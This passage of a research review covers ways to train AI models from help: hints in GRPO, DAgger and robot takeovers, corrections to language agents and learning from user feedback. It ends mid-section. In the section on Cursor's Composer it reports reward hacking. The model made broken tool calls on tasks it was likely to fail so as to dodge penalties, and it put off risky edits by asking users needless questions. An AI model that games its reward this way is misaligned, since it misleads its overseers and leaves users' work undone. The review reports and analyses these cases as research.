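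Training a student to imitate complete solutions by others works much worse. When Qu and colleagues fine-tuned their student on the full human solutions, its AIME score fell from 48% to 34%. Liao and colleagues fine-tuned three students on the full reasoning of DeepSeek-R1, and average scores fell by 10 to 24 points. Yang and colleagues found that their student assigned the highest probability to its own attempts with one corrected step and the lowest to reference solutions. Training on text very unlike the student's own tends to disrupt its reasoning or make it memorise the text.

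If the result carries over to agents, the best training example a company could take from the invoice record would be the agent's own work up to the choice of customer key, followed by the right choice as if the agent had made it, and nothing after that. A full demonstration by the engineer contains far more information but could be worse to imitate.

### Hints that restore the signal but teach little

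Any hint that turns a group of failures into a mixed group gives GRPO something to learn from. Xia and colleagues tested whether that is enough. In their method, HiLL, the model that writes the hints sees the problem, one of the student's failed attempts and the reference solution. For each hint it earns the reward

$$R = u(p_h)\, e^{-\hat\rho/T}$$

where $u(p_h)$ is the chance of a mixed group at the student's pass rate with the hint. $\hat\rho$ is the hint reliance of the successful attempts, averaged over the length of the text and set to zero if negative. $T$ is a constant, 0.3 in the main experiments, and a smaller value penalises reliance more severely.

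The formula can reverse the ranking of the two geometry hints described earlier, where the vague hint had a 67% chance of producing a mixed group and the detailed one had a 98% chance. Suppose the vague hint has an average reliance of 0.05 and the detailed one 0.2. Their rewards are then $0.67 \times 0.85 = 0.57$ and $0.98 \times 0.51 = 0.50$, so training the hint writer favors the vague hint.

For comparison, Xia and colleagues trained another hint writer on the first factor alone. Both writers greatly reduced the number of groups in which every attempt failed, but with the simpler reward, the student's successes depended more and more on the hints as training went on. For a Llama student, the average unaided score on the mathematics benchmarks was 21.9% after plain GRPO, 23.7% with the simpler hint writer and 24.6% with the full reward. For a Qwen student, the scores were 41.1%, 42.7% and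 44.2%. Restoring the signal therefore helped by itself, but between a third and a half of the total gain came from choosing hints that the student could do without.

Chen and colleagues found the same tendency when they compared four kinds of help. Abstract cues about the knowledge needed gave the best unaided scores, followed by the first quarter of a solution and then by an explanation of why the answer is right. Giving the answer itself did serious harm, because the student learned to copy it. But concrete help was also useful in an experiment by Zhang, Wu and colleagues, who removed one kind of hint at a time. The student's performance fell most without the calculation steps, presumably because the vaguer hints left some problems unsolved.

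The experiments conflict on who should write the hints. In Chen and colleagues' NuRL experiment, hints from a stronger model, o4-mini, beat the student's own for all three students. Liao and colleagues found the opposite on their 4,500 hardest problems. Their students wrote new hints throughout training, so the hints could keep up with what the students had learned, while NuRL's students wrote all of theirs beforehand. HiLL, whose hint writer reads the student's failed attempt, did better than either approach on the student models used in both its experiments and those of Liao and colleagues. That would favour a person who reads the agent's log over one who writes general advice in advance.

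### A teacher model that writes and checks the hints

*QuestA* and AutoScaffold allow a comparison of training speed as well as final scores. *QuestA* (2025) describes training Nemotron-1.5B on 26,000 hard mathematics problems with partial solutions in the prompt. The prompt includes half of each solution for the first 100 steps and a quarter after that. The model reached an average of 61.1% on five benchmarks after 1,100 training steps, while a variant of GRPO without hints reached 60.4% after 2,000.

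In *AutoScaffold*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues started from the same partial solutions but let a teacher model decide how much of each one to show. Their student reached 62.4% in 350 steps, about a third as many as *QuestA* took. This is some of the most direct evidence that better help can make learning faster, which the rate link depends on. The step count leaves out the teacher's work, which cost only a few dollars per run, and the effort of preparing the solutions.

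Every ten training steps, the teacher, GPT-5.5, checks the student's success rates, reads some of its attempts and diagnoses why the student fails. It then writes a strategy for a whole class of tasks. Before the new strategy is used, the program tests the student on held-out tasks with no strategy, with the current one and with the new one, and the teacher decides which to keep.

The largest gain came on ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, with a student model of 1.5 billion weights. In chores with two objects, the student often picked the first one up again after putting it down, or never looked for the second. The teacher wrote a strategy for finding and placing the second object. Without any strategies in the prompt, the trained student succeeded on 93.9% of tasks, 7.2 points more than the best plain method. The two success rates average the six types of chore differently,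 and averaging them the same way would widen the gap to about nine points. However, the plain method's result comes from an earlier paper, not from a new run under the same conditions.

Gains on other tasks were smaller: 4.0 points on answering questions with a search tool, 1.4 to 2.0 on mathematics, and 1 to 4 on writing correct code for graphics processors. The search result is good evidence of transfer to new tasks, because the student trained on questions from two sources and improved as much on five other sets of questions as on those two.

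Bad help was worse than no help in two experiments by Zhang, Hu and colleagues. When they gave the student a fixed bank of skills that another project had published for ALFWorld, the student scored 8.1 points below plain training. When they let the teacher put its strategies into use without testing them first, success fell by 14.1 points, which also left it below plain training. A strategy that fixes the few failures the teacher has read may mislead the student on every other task of that type. An engineer's correction could have the same problem, since the invoice tests show only that it worked on the invoice job.

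The strategies given as help also became outdated during training. At several points, the researchers compared 20 more steps of training with the revised strategies, the previous strategies and no strategies. The revised strategies gave the best result every time.

### How large the gains are

The table gives each method's gain on tests without hints. Unless otherwise noted, the gain is in percentage points over plain reinforcement learning, averaged over several benchmarks.

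| Experiment | Students | Training tasks | Source of the hints | Unaided gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang, Wu and colleagues, Scaf-GRPO | Five, 1.5 to 7 billion weights | Filtered mathematics problems | DeepSeek-R1, from known solutions | 2.7 to 5.7; none in the rerun |
| Qu and colleagues, POPE | Qwen3-4B | 256 hard mathematics problems | Human solutions | 3.5 on AIME, 6.8 on HMMT; 0.1 and 3.4 with easier problems added |
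| Chen and colleagues, NuRL | Three, 3 to 4 billion | 8,300 mathematics and science questions | The student, or o4-mini | 0.8 to 1.8, or 1.4 to 3.4 |
| Liao and colleagues, SAGE | Three, 3 to 7 billion | 15,000 mathematics problems | The student, from reference solutions | 1.2 to 2.0 |
| Xia and colleagues, HiLL | Two, 3 and 7 billion | The same 15,000 | A second model in training | 2.7 and 3.1 |
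| *QuestA* | Nemotron-1.5B | 26,000 hard mathematics problems | Partial solutions | 0.7, in about half the steps |
| Zhang, Hu and colleagues, AutoScaffold | Five, 1.5 to 8 billion | Chores, search, mathematics, code | GPT-5.5; partial solutions in mathematics | 7.2 on chores, 4.0 on search, 1.4 to 2.0 on mathematics |
| Yang and colleagues, InT | Qwen3-4B | About 1,100 hard mathematics problems | The student, from reference solutions | Almost 14 over the untrained model |

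Most of the gains from hints are between one and six points. For comparison, plain GRPO raised the scores of Liao and colleagues' three student models by 2.9 to 4.1 points, and adding hints increased those gains by between a third and a half.

Those hints also slowed training. With one student, SAGE took 2.3 times as long as plain GRPO to run the same number of steps, and HiLL took 2.6 times as long. A quicker version of SAGE took 1.2 times as long, but its gains shrank to between 0.2 and 1.1 points. It is unclear how much of the advantage would remain if plain GRPO had the same computing time. NuRL makes a fairer comparison in this respect, because plain GRPO got 16 rollouts for every problem while the hinted student got 8, plus another 8 only if all of those failed.

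Stronger students have less to gain from hints on a given set of problems. In Liao and colleagues' experiments, the share of problems that the Llama student never solved fell from 40% with plain GRPO to 30% with hints. For the much stronger Qwen3-4B, it fell from 1.3% to 1.0%. Developers can look for harder problems, as Qu and colleagues did, but then somebody has to supply the solutions. People would be hardest to replace in this role for the leading models, because there may be no stronger model that can do it.

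### New abilities or more reliable ones

Some researchers doubt that reinforcement learning adds abilities at all. In their view, it makes a model do reliably what it could already do now and then. The usual test is pass@k, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts at a task succeeds. For a task with pass rate $p$ it is

$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

When $k$ is in the hundreds, the chance of solving a task at least once in $k$ attempts shows roughly which tasks a model can solve at all. Suppose an untrained model has a pass rate of 30% on one problem and 1% on another, and training raises the first to 90% but lowers the second to zero. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 15.5% to 45%. But with 256 attempts, the untrained model will almost certainly solve the first problem and has a 92% chance of solving the second, while the trained model can solve only the first.

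*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reports that, across several model families and training methods, trained models outperformed the models they started from when given one attempt but did worse when given many. The original models could already produce the lines of reasoning that the trained models used. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, did add new ways of reasoning. Others reply that such experiments train for too short a time or test on tasks that the original model can nearly always solve in enough attempts. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training can go beyond the original model's abilities.

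Hints might get past the limit, because they produce successes that the student would almost never find alone. The results partly support this. On Qu and colleagues' hard problems, the share solved within 16 attempts rose from 33% after plain training to 43% with openings, but 16 attempts are too few to show everything a model can solve. Yang and colleagues fine-tuned a student on corrected steps, and it did better than the original model at every $k$ from 16 to 1,024, including on new problems, though they measured this on only 32 problems from each set. *QuestA* also improved pass@k.

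Chen and colleagues tested their Llama student with up to 1,024 attempts per problem. On one mathematics benchmark, the original model already solved 96% of the problems in that many attempts, and no training method improved on that. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, plain GRPO left the figure at about 63%, the student's own hints raised it to 70%, and hints from o4-mini raised it to 95%. But GPQA is multiple choice, and a model that guessed at random would get every question right at least once in 1,024 tries, so a rise in pass@1,024 may only mean that the student varies its answers more. On a set of questions about dates, the student's own hints raised the figure from 86% to 94%, but those questions also have few plausible answers.

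The dispute matters less for the learning link than it may seem, because the autonomous limit depends on a stated success rate. A model that goes from solving a task once in a thousand attempts to solving it half the time has extended its limit, and would seem newly capable to an employer who wants the invoices rebuilt, even if the ability was there before.

It matters more for how long such gains can continue. If hints only make rare successes common, they stop helping once the model reliably solves everything it could occasionally solve before. Further progress would then require a better starting model or help that contains something the model lacks. Qu and colleagues expect hints to fall short on problems the model can't solve even occasionally, and think it may have to train on the solutions themselves. In their own experiment, training on solutions made the model worse.

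## Training experiments with people correcting agents live

Robotics researchers have tested a kind of help that resembles the engineer's correction more closely than written hints do. A person watches a robot practise, takes the controls when an attempt goes wrong and hands them back afterwards. This trains the robot's policy, a network that turns camera images and joint positions into the next movement. The researchers then test the robot with nobody at the controls.

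### Why copying an expert fails

The simplest way to teach a policy is to record an expert doing the task and train the policy to choose the same actions. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) explains why this works badly on long tasks. The recordings cover only situations the expert got into, so after a mistake the policy is in a situation it has never seen, where it makes more mistakes and drifts further from what was recorded. In one experiment, a policy learned to play Super Mario Bros. from a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The policy often got stuck right against an obstacle, and the recordings had no examples of how to get out of that position.

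Suppose a task has $T$ steps, each bad step costs at most 1, and the policy errs with probability $\epsilon$ per step in the expert's situations. A first mistake at step $t$ can spoil that step and all the later ones. Adding up the possibilities gives an expected extra cost of at most

$$\epsilon\,\big(T + (T-1) + \dots + 1\big) = \epsilon\,\frac{T(T+1)}{2} \le T^2\epsilon$$

The number of bad steps can therefore grow with the square of the task's length, and on some tasks it does. With one error per 1,000 steps, the bound $T^2\epsilon$ is 10 bad steps for a 100-step task and 40 for a 200-step one.

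Their remedy, DAgger (short for "dataset aggregation"), collects the expert's actions in the learner's own situations.

1. Train a policy on the expert's demonstrations.
2. Let the policy act, and record the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what to do in each of them.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy and repeat.

After enough rounds, the best of these policies takes at most $uT\epsilon_N$ extra bad steps, plus a constant. Here $\epsilon_N$ is the lowest error rate that any single policy could have achieved on the situations from all the rounds, and $u$ is the most bad steps that one wrong action can add to the rest of the task if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can always recover within a few steps, $u$ is small and the bound grows only in proportion to the task's length, $T$. With $u = 5$ and one error per 1,000 steps, the main term is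 half a bad step for a 100-step task and one for a 200-step task. If one mistake can ruin everything after it, $u$ can be as large as $T$, and the bound again grows with the square of the length. The proof also requires a learning method that does almost as well, on average, as the best fixed policy in hindsight, which can be guaranteed for simple models but not for large neural networks.

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger in a racing game on a track that floats in space, with a person as the expert. A policy trained only to copy the person's laps didn't improve with more laps, because the laps were all alike and rarely showed how to recover from a mistake. After 15 rounds with one lap of data each, DAgger produced a policy that never fell off the track.

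### From advice to takeovers

DAgger is awkward for human experts. In one version, the person has to supply the right steering while the policy drives, without feeling the effect. In another, control switches at random between the person and the policy, which feels like a delay in the controls and can make the person overcorrect. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) lets the person decide when to step in. The policy drives until the person thinks the car is in danger. The person then brings the car back to safety and returns control, and only these recoveries are added to the training data.

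Kelly and colleagues tried HG-DAgger on a real car that had to weave between simulated parked cars. The policy trained only by copying the person left the road six times and had one collision. The DAgger policy left the road once and had one collision, while the HG-DAgger policy did neither. Kelly and colleagues caution that the test was too small for firm conclusions. They also warn that the method doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't quickly notice and react to danger.

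HG-DAgger only copies what the person did. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) describes HIL-SERL, a system that uses takeovers in reinforcement learning instead. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations and an image classifier that judges whether an attempt has succeeded. While the robot practises, an operator with a 3D mouse can take over at any time. The program keeps one store of demonstrations and one of the robot's experience, and draws equally from both for each update. Takeovers go into both stores, so updates sample them more often, but the reward still determines which actions the policy learns to prefer.

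The tasks included fitting a memory card into a motherboard, assembling an IKEA shelf and a car dashboard, and whipping a single block out of a Jenga tower. Nearly all took between one and two and a half hours of training, but threading a timing belt onto its pulleys took six. The policies trained with reinforcement learning succeeded without help in every test attempt, usually 100 per task, while imitation policies succeeded in 49.7% on average. On most tasks, the imitation policies were trained using HG-DAgger with the same number of attempts and a similar number of interventions, so reinforcement learning produced much better results from a similar amount of help. It also made the robots 1.8 times faster on average, because it rewarded quick success rather than matching the operator's pace.

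To test the effect of live corrections, the researchers trained the robot without them on three tasks, using 200 demonstrations instead of the usual 20 to 30. Success fell from 100% to 48% on the memory card task and from 100% to zero on the dashboard task, but stayed at 100% for flipping an object in a pan. Corrections evidently mattered when the robot had to react continuously to what it touched, and much less when it could largely plan the movement in advance. The Jenga result isn't evidence for corrections either, because that policy trained on 30 demonstrations without live help.

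Luo and colleagues found that the robot learned faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. They advise against long takeovers that repeatedly steer the robot all the way to success, especially early in training. The program then overestimates how promising the situations before the takeovers are, because the success came from the person's help, and training can become unstable.

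### Corrections of mixed quality

*ROVE* (2026) addresses operators' hesitation when they take over from a robot. This is a small problem with a 3D mouse but a large one with a humanoid robot, whose operator controls the body and both hands through motion capture. At takeover, the operator's pose doesn't quite match the robot's, so even skilled operators hesitate, pull the hands back or spend time adapting before they make progress. A policy that copies the whole takeover learns the hesitation too. When the researchers trained an HG-DAgger policy on all the human actions, it did worse on both tasks than a policy trained only on demonstrations.

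The method divides each corrected attempt into the robot's own part, the operator's adaptation and the recovery. It places a penalty at the end of the adaptation so that the policy doesn't learn the fumbling in that phase as part of the solution. A second network estimates how well the attempt is going at each moment. The policy then learns to prefer the actions that this network rates highest, whether the robot or the operator performed them. Over three rounds, success rose from 45% to 80% on erasing a whiteboard and from 56.7% to 86.7% on putting bread into a toaster.

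Whiteboard success fell to 50% when the penalty was moved to the start of the takeover, but that run also changed another setting, which by itself had lowered success to 65%. The position of the penalty therefore accounts for about 15 points, or three of the 20 test attempts. The comparison with HG-DAgger is better evidence that a trainer shouldn't treat everything a helper does as correct.

### Interventions fall as the policy improves

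*ALOE* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) started from a model that more closely resembles language agents. The model has about three billion weights, takes instructions in words and had already learned from many other tasks. In each round, a person watched it work and took over after recoverable mistakes. Once the team had 50 to 100 successful attempts, it retrained the model and began the next round.

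On a phone assembly task, unaided success rose from 10% after the first demonstrations to 65%, 75% and 95% in three rounds. Meanwhile, the share of recorded frames with a person in control fell from 81.2% to 6.0%. A DAgger version, which copied only successful attempts, reached 55%. On the other tasks, final success was 80% for packing a phone (43% with DAgger), 87% for sorting objects (82%) and 58.7% for folding laundry (43%).

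These figures meet Pea's condition that support should fade as the learner improves. They don't show how much of the improvement came from the corrections, because every version in the comparison had human help, and people would intervene less whatever had made the policy better. The first figure also shows that people did most of the work at the start, so their help was far from occasional then.

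On objects with new shapes and colours, the sorting policy succeeded 68.8% of the time and the DAgger version 62.5%. With 60 attempts each, the difference is within the margin of error, but both policies learned something that applied beyond the training objects. Yang, Wang and colleagues say the method's main limitation is that it still needs human supervision.

### Handing over the supervisor's work

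Chen, Zou and colleagues (2026) list three limits of human supervisors in *Accelerating Robotic Reinforcement Learning with Agent Guidance*: each robot needs its own supervisor, people correct more slowly and less accurately as they tire over long sessions, and some people give better corrections than others. Their system, AGPS, replaces the supervisor with a model that processes images and text. A monitor compares each attempt with expert demonstrations and calls the model only when the attempt strays unusually far from them. The model finds the relevant objects in the camera image and sets points for the robot to move through. It also draws a box around the relevant part of the workspace, and the system blocks movements outside it.

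With this guidance, a robot learned to insert a USB plug reliably in eight minutes. On a second task, hanging a decorative knot on a hook, AGPS reached 90% success after 42 minutes and 100% after 50, while HIL-SERL with a human operator stayed at zero until minute 42. Each percentage comes from only ten attempts. The two methods also differed in more than who guided the robot, because the human operator had no box to restrict the robot's search. The researchers credit the box for the gain on the USB task.

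Acting alone, the guiding model failed to insert the plug in all ten attempts because it couldn't locate the socket precisely enough. Its estimate of the location was still roughly right, and the robot learned the fine movement by practice. This qualifies the earlier point that leading models may have no stronger model to teach them, because a helper may need only the knowledge that the learner lacks.

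*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) goes further by letting the system learn when to help. A small network chooses between the learning policy and two automatic helpers, one that steers back towards a successful demonstration and one that follows a programmed plan for the task. The network regularly lets the policy act unaided for a while to test what it can do. A person steps in only for safety.

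Across five tasks, the trained policies succeeded 89.67% of the time, and people controlled the robot for 0.77% of the training steps. On the same tasks, HIL-SERL succeeded 83.67% of the time, with people in control for 54.03% of the steps. The robot in the first system still needed about as much help, since some form of assistance was active for about 56% of the steps, but almost all of it was automatic. People's work shifted to preparing for training, because the system still starts from human demonstrations.

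Several of these experiments included a version without live help, which is the comparison that the learning link needs.

| Experiment | Task | Live help from | Success without it | Success with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luo and colleagues | Memory card | A person | 48% | 100% |
| Luo and colleagues | Car dashboard | A person | 0% | 100% |
| Luo and colleagues | Flipping an object | A person | 100% | 100% |
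| Chen, Zou and colleagues | USB plug | A model | 0% | 100% |
| Chen, Zou and colleagues | Hanging a knot | A model | 0% | 100% |
| Lin and colleagues | Moving a ring | Automatic helpers | 0% | 88% |
| Lin and colleagues | Folding a towel | Automatic helpers | 0% | 85% |

The theory of near misses predicts the zeros. In these tasks, agents learned within the available time only with live help, and they kept the skill after the help stopped. The last four rows matter most for the rate link. If automatic helpers can supply the corrections, the number of available people doesn't limit how fast models learn from them, but then human guidance no longer drives the improvement.

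### Corrections to language agents

Evidence from language agents is much thinner. Zavattari, Tommasi and Prencipe (2026), in *Human Interventions as Labels*, studied five models with about 2 to 14 billion weights on a deliberately tiny task. The agent sees three items and a one-line request, such as to ship the draft addressed to Sam, and must either act or ask a question. It should act when only one item fits, but in those cases four of the models asked a question 84 to 90% of the time, and the fifth did so 36% of the time.

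A fixed rule with access to the right answer, rather than a person, decided when to intervene and supplied the correction. To check the rule, two people judged 60 episodes without seeing its verdicts. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, an independent annotator's agreement with the rule was 0.90 and the first author's was 0.93. The independent annotator's figure is more reliable because the episode labels accidentally revealed the answers to the first author.

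The researchers then fine-tuned each model on the corrections, mixed with its own replies from episodes that had needed no correction. On new requests, the models asked far fewer unnecessary questions. For the Qwen model, a combined measure of watching and intervening fell by 78 to 86%. But in all three runs, Qwen also asked 11 to 14 fewer questions per roughly 100 requests that really were ambiguous, and it began to repeat questions the user had already answered. For the other four models, nine of ten runs met all the criteria the researchers had set beforehand. Restricting training to the layers where the decision forms removed Qwen's side effects but worsened the results for three other models, one of which stopped asking questions altogether.

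Two further findings affect what a company could learn from its records. In four of the five models, the internal activity correctly represented the request as clear even when the model asked a question, so the correction changed a habit rather than supplying missing knowledge. Earlier, agents had repeated already answered questions in 45 to 67% of episodes because the agent harness hadn't shown them their own previous question. After the researchers fixed the harness, the problem disappeared in both models they retested. Training on corrections of these repeats would have changed the weights to compensate for a software error.

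The experiment shows that fine-tuning on corrections can reduce the need for further corrections, and that a correction can have unwanted effects elsewhere. It cannot show how agents learn from real supervisors, who misjudge and tire, or from corrections in the middle of a long job. It also gives little evidence about extending what agents can do on their own, because the models could already do the task. Zavattari and colleagues do not claim that the results transfer to records of real agents at work.

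### Which robotics findings should carry over

The case for correcting the learner's own attempts is the most likely to hold for language agents. An engineer demonstrating the invoice job would never identify customers by email address, so the demonstration wouldn't show how to notice and undo that choice. The mathematics experiments support this, since students learned more from one corrected step in their own attempt than from complete solutions by others.

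The warning about rescues should also apply here, though the mechanism differs. GRPO doesn't estimate how promising each situation is, but if the engineer's sentence turns a failure into a success, GRPO would reinforce the whole rollout, including the earlier mistaken choice of email addresses. A company would have to remove that mistake or label it as one. For the same reason, it should filter out the engineer's own false starts, as *ROVE* does with the operator's.

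The size of the gains probably won't carry over to language models. Most of these robots started with only a few demonstrations of a single task and almost never succeeded alone, whereas a language model starts with broad knowledge and often has a pass rate above zero. A robot also makes one attempt at a time, and a person often has to reset the scene. A developer can find rare successes by running thousands of copies of a coding agent at once. This advantage shrinks as tasks grow longer, because an attempt that takes days of computing is expensive to repeat, so human corrections should help most on the longest tasks.

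Agents are also hardest to correct on those tasks. An operator notices within a second that a gripper has missed its target and can usually recover in a few movements, so $u$ in DAgger's bound is small. The wrong customer key may go unnoticed for hours, and by then much of the code depends on it. Unless someone reviews such choices early, $u$ is large, and DAgger's guarantee is not much better than the one for copying.

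## Models trained on corrections from their users

In the experiments described so far, researchers arranged the help in order to train models. People who use AI products also correct them to get their own work done, and a developer that can keep those corrections gets them at almost no cost.

Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, measured how common such corrections are in WildChat, a public collection of more than a million conversations with ChatGPT. They used a model to classify the users' messages. About 27% opened a conversation, 40% made a new request, and 26.5% repeated a request with feedback, such as a clarification or a complaint. Only 1.25% expressed satisfaction. After the fifth turn of a conversation, 83% of messages repeated a request with feedback.

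Ordinary use supplies a lot of feedback, but much of it concerns tone, length or format. A request for a more formal email, for example, doesn't show that the model failed at a task it could nearly do. To support the claim that occasional help makes AI improve faster than autonomous tests suggest, corrections need to turn failures into successes, preferably on long tasks.

### Three ways to use a correction

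A developer can turn the engineer's sentence about account numbers into training data in three ways.

| Route | Use of the invoice record | What the model can learn from it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | The complaint counts as a low score for the agent's work | Something in the work was wrong |
| Corrected target | The code that the engineer finally kept becomes the right answer to the original request | What the finished work should look like |
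| Revised answer | The agent's behaviour after reading the complaint becomes the model for its behaviour before | Which of its own choices the complaint would change |

All three routes train the model on the original request without the engineer's sentence. This avoids the main weakness of hints, which is that the reward mostly trains the steps the hint doesn't cover. The routes differ in how much of the engineer's knowledge reaches the model and in how easily a bad signal reaches it.

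### A new version of Composer every five hours

Cursor, which makes a code editor with built-in AI, trains its models with rewards. It first tried the method on Tab, which completes code as a programmer types, and then on Composer, its coding agent. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, calls the method highly effective for Tab but gives no figures. For Composer, it describes a five-step cycle.

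1. Cursor gives users the current version of Composer and records how they respond to its work.
2. It converts billions of tokens (words or pieces of words) from these interactions into rewards.
3. It adjusts the model's weights to make well-received behaviour more likely.
4. It runs the new version on its own coding tests to check that nothing has become much worse.
5. If the results are good, it releases the new version to users.

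The cycle takes about five hours, which is short enough that users are reacting to the same model the program is updating, or nearly the same one. Jackson and colleagues use real people because, they say, simulating a computer is much easier than simulating the person who directs the agent. But the resulting signal is noisy, so the model needs very large batches to improve.

In a live comparison using Composer 1.5, users kept the agent's edits 2.28% more often and sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often. The agent also responded 10.3% faster. The company reported these figures itself and didn't publish the starting rates or the number of users. It also didn't say how many five-hour cycles the comparison covered, so the figures can't show how fast Composer was improving.

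Composer also learned to earn reward without doing better work, a problem known as reward hacking. Cursor at first discarded every example with a broken tool call. Composer learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, which avoided the penalty for failing. Cursor fixed this by counting broken calls as bad examples.

The other case matters more for autonomy. Composer's reward depended partly on the edits it made, and it received no penalty for code it didn't write, so it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user clarifying questions. The share of responses with edits fell steeply until Cursor changed the reward. An agent that asks the engineer to make every hard decision makes few mistakes but completes less on its own. Training on users' reactions can therefore lower the autonomous limit if developers reward the wrong thing.

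Jackson and colleagues argue that a model has a harder time getting away with cheating when it works with real users than in simulated tasks, because users notice when their work isn't getting done. But the company's monitoring caught the problem with the questions, and the way the reward counted users' reactions at the time had been causing it.

### Training on the code that users keep

The corrected-target route passes on more of what the user knows. *Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used it to train a code-completion model for developers at Tencent Cloud. Each time the model makes a suggestion, the system records the code just before and just after the cursor, then tracks what appears between them as the developer works. When the developer moves to another file or changes the code on either side, the system takes whatever is in the gap as the answer the model should have given.

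This raw answer is often too long, because the developer may have written several more lines. Another language model cuts it down to what the developer needed at the moment of the suggestion. Automatic checks remove faulty code, passwords and similar material, and the system uses fewer examples of unusual behaviour, such as pasting in a large block.

The product had over 10,000 daily users, who made an average of 273 completion requests each, or about 2.7 million a day. The main training set contained 50,000 examples, less than 2% of one day's requests, so the number of available corrections hardly limits training for short completions.

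Over five months, as the team improved how it selected and prepared the data, the share of suggestions that developers accepted rose from 25.7% to 35.7%. Users outside the company accepted 37.6% of the model's suggestions, compared with 25.0% for the version trained only on conventional human data. In a separate test on Python code, performance tended to improve as the training set grew from 30,000 to 200,000 examples, with no sign of levelling off.

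Part of the rise in acceptance may have come from the model learning when not to make a suggestion. Dong and colleagues also trained it on examples where the correct output was no suggestion, about one for every ten examples with code. A model that withholds its doubtful suggestions gets a higher acceptance rate without writing better code. The share of all code that came from the model rose much less, from 35.2% to 38.3%, though that increase shows that the model did more than withhold suggestions.

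It is also unclear how much the corrections themselves contributed, because the new model's training examples were shaped to match the product, while the older model had learned from conventional data. Dong and colleagues didn't report a comparison with a third model trained on equally well-prepared examples made by cutting gaps in finished code. That comparison would show whether it matters that a developer had just replaced or accepted a suggestion at the gap.

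Imitating users' code helped here, although imitating other people's solutions made students worse in the mathematics experiments. The length of the examples probably explains much of the difference. A code completion is often a single line that the model could easily have written, while a full mathematical solution replaces the student's whole way of reasoning. Long agent tasks are more like the mathematical solutions in this respect.

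Dong and colleagues leave such jobs to future work. They expect the training example would have to be a whole sequence of actions or file changes instead of one piece of code. When a job takes days or weeks, it is also hard to tell which of the agent's proposals led to the final result.

### Learning from the model's own second attempt

A language model can often improve its answer after reading a complaint about it. The third route trains the model to give that improved answer straight away. Because the model writes the improved answer itself, the training text stays close to its own style, which worked well in the experiments with corrected steps in mathematics.

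Jin and colleagues had a Llama model with eight billion weights rewrite its previous answer in response to WildChat messages that contained feedback. They used a reward model, which predicts how much a person would like an answer, to discard rewrites that scored lower than the originals. They trained the Llama model to prefer the remaining rewrites to the originals, then used a judge model to compare its answers with ChatGPT's in conversations held back from training. The judge preferred the Llama model's answers to ChatGPT's 32.5% of the time before this training and 52.0% of the time after it.

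Most of that gain did not depend on what the users wrote. Jin and colleagues trained another copy on answers that the model had regenerated without seeing the feedback or its earlier answer, and that copy scored 46.3%. So almost 14 of the 19.5 points came from generating new answers and training on them. On AlpacaEval, a standard test of following instructions, scores rose from 20.9% to 34.7% without the feedback and to 35.2% with it, a difference of half a point.

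The filter, in which another model sorted the feedback, mattered far more. Without it, training on the rewrites raised scores on the tests based on users' conversations by 2.5 points instead of 23.4.

The set-up may understate how much users' feedback can help. WildChat users were complaining about ChatGPT's answers, but the researchers had replaced those answers with new ones from Llama, so some complaints no longer matched the answers before them. A company that trains on complaints about its own model's answers doesn't have this problem.

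For reasoning tasks, Jin and colleagues simulated the users. They took 10,000 incorrect solutions to mathematics problems in which people had already marked the wrong steps, and generated messages that pointed to a mistake without correcting it. Training on the model's revised solutions raised average accuracy on four unaided reasoning tests from 26.5% to 31.8%. The improvement extended to science questions, although the training used only mathematics. Of their results, this one comes closest to showing that training on guidance improves unaided performance, but they didn't train a copy without the error messages for comparison. Because the regenerated answers achieved so much in the other experiment, the messages may account for only part of the gain.

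Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, found a way to do without the rewrite. They compare the probability of each token in the original answer with the probability it would have had if the model had already seen the user's next message. For token $y_i$, the strength of the update is

$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x, o, y_{<i})}{\pi(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}$$

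where $x$ is the conversation so far, $o$ is the user's next message and $y_{<i}$ is the part of the answer before the token. A negative value makes the token less likely in future.

If the agent chooses the email address with 99% probability, but would do so with only 2% probability after reading the engineer's sentence, the value for that choice is $\log(0.02/0.99) \approx -3.9$, which pushes the model strongly away from it. For code unrelated to identifying customers, the two probabilities are almost the same, so the value is close to zero. The update therefore falls mainly on the mistake, unlike in GRPO. When a user changes the subject, most values are also near zero, and the model learns little from the message.

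The method depends on the model understanding the complaint, and it can't tell a general lesson from a peculiarity of one company.

Kleine Buening and colleagues trained four models, with four to eight billion weights, on 14,000 real conversations. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3% to 51.9% on AlpacaEval and from 14.0% to 15.5% on a set of hard mathematics and coding questions. Qwen3-4B gained 8.2 points on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 on the hard questions. The conversations came from a collection of about 3% of WildChat, chosen for containing feedback. When trained on randomly selected conversations instead, Qwen3-8B gained 1.4 points on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 on the hard questions.

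As a check, the researchers trained Qwen3-4B to imitate the logged answers, which came from older ChatGPT models, and its AlpacaEval score fell from 37.9% to 18.9%. The gains therefore can't have come from copying those answers. They show that a model can learn from users' complaints, but the effect on hard problems was small and sometimes negative.

### When learning from users makes a model worse

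These experiments trained a model once on a fixed dataset, or for a short time. When a developer continuously trains on user feedback, each version learns from reactions to the last one, so errors can build up. *Learning through Discernment* (Kongsilp, 2026) tested this with a very small model (Qwen3 with 0.6 billion weights) in a simulated online shop. The model worked on 30 shopping requests a day, and each night it trained on the attempts that a judge had accepted as good. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some for a year.

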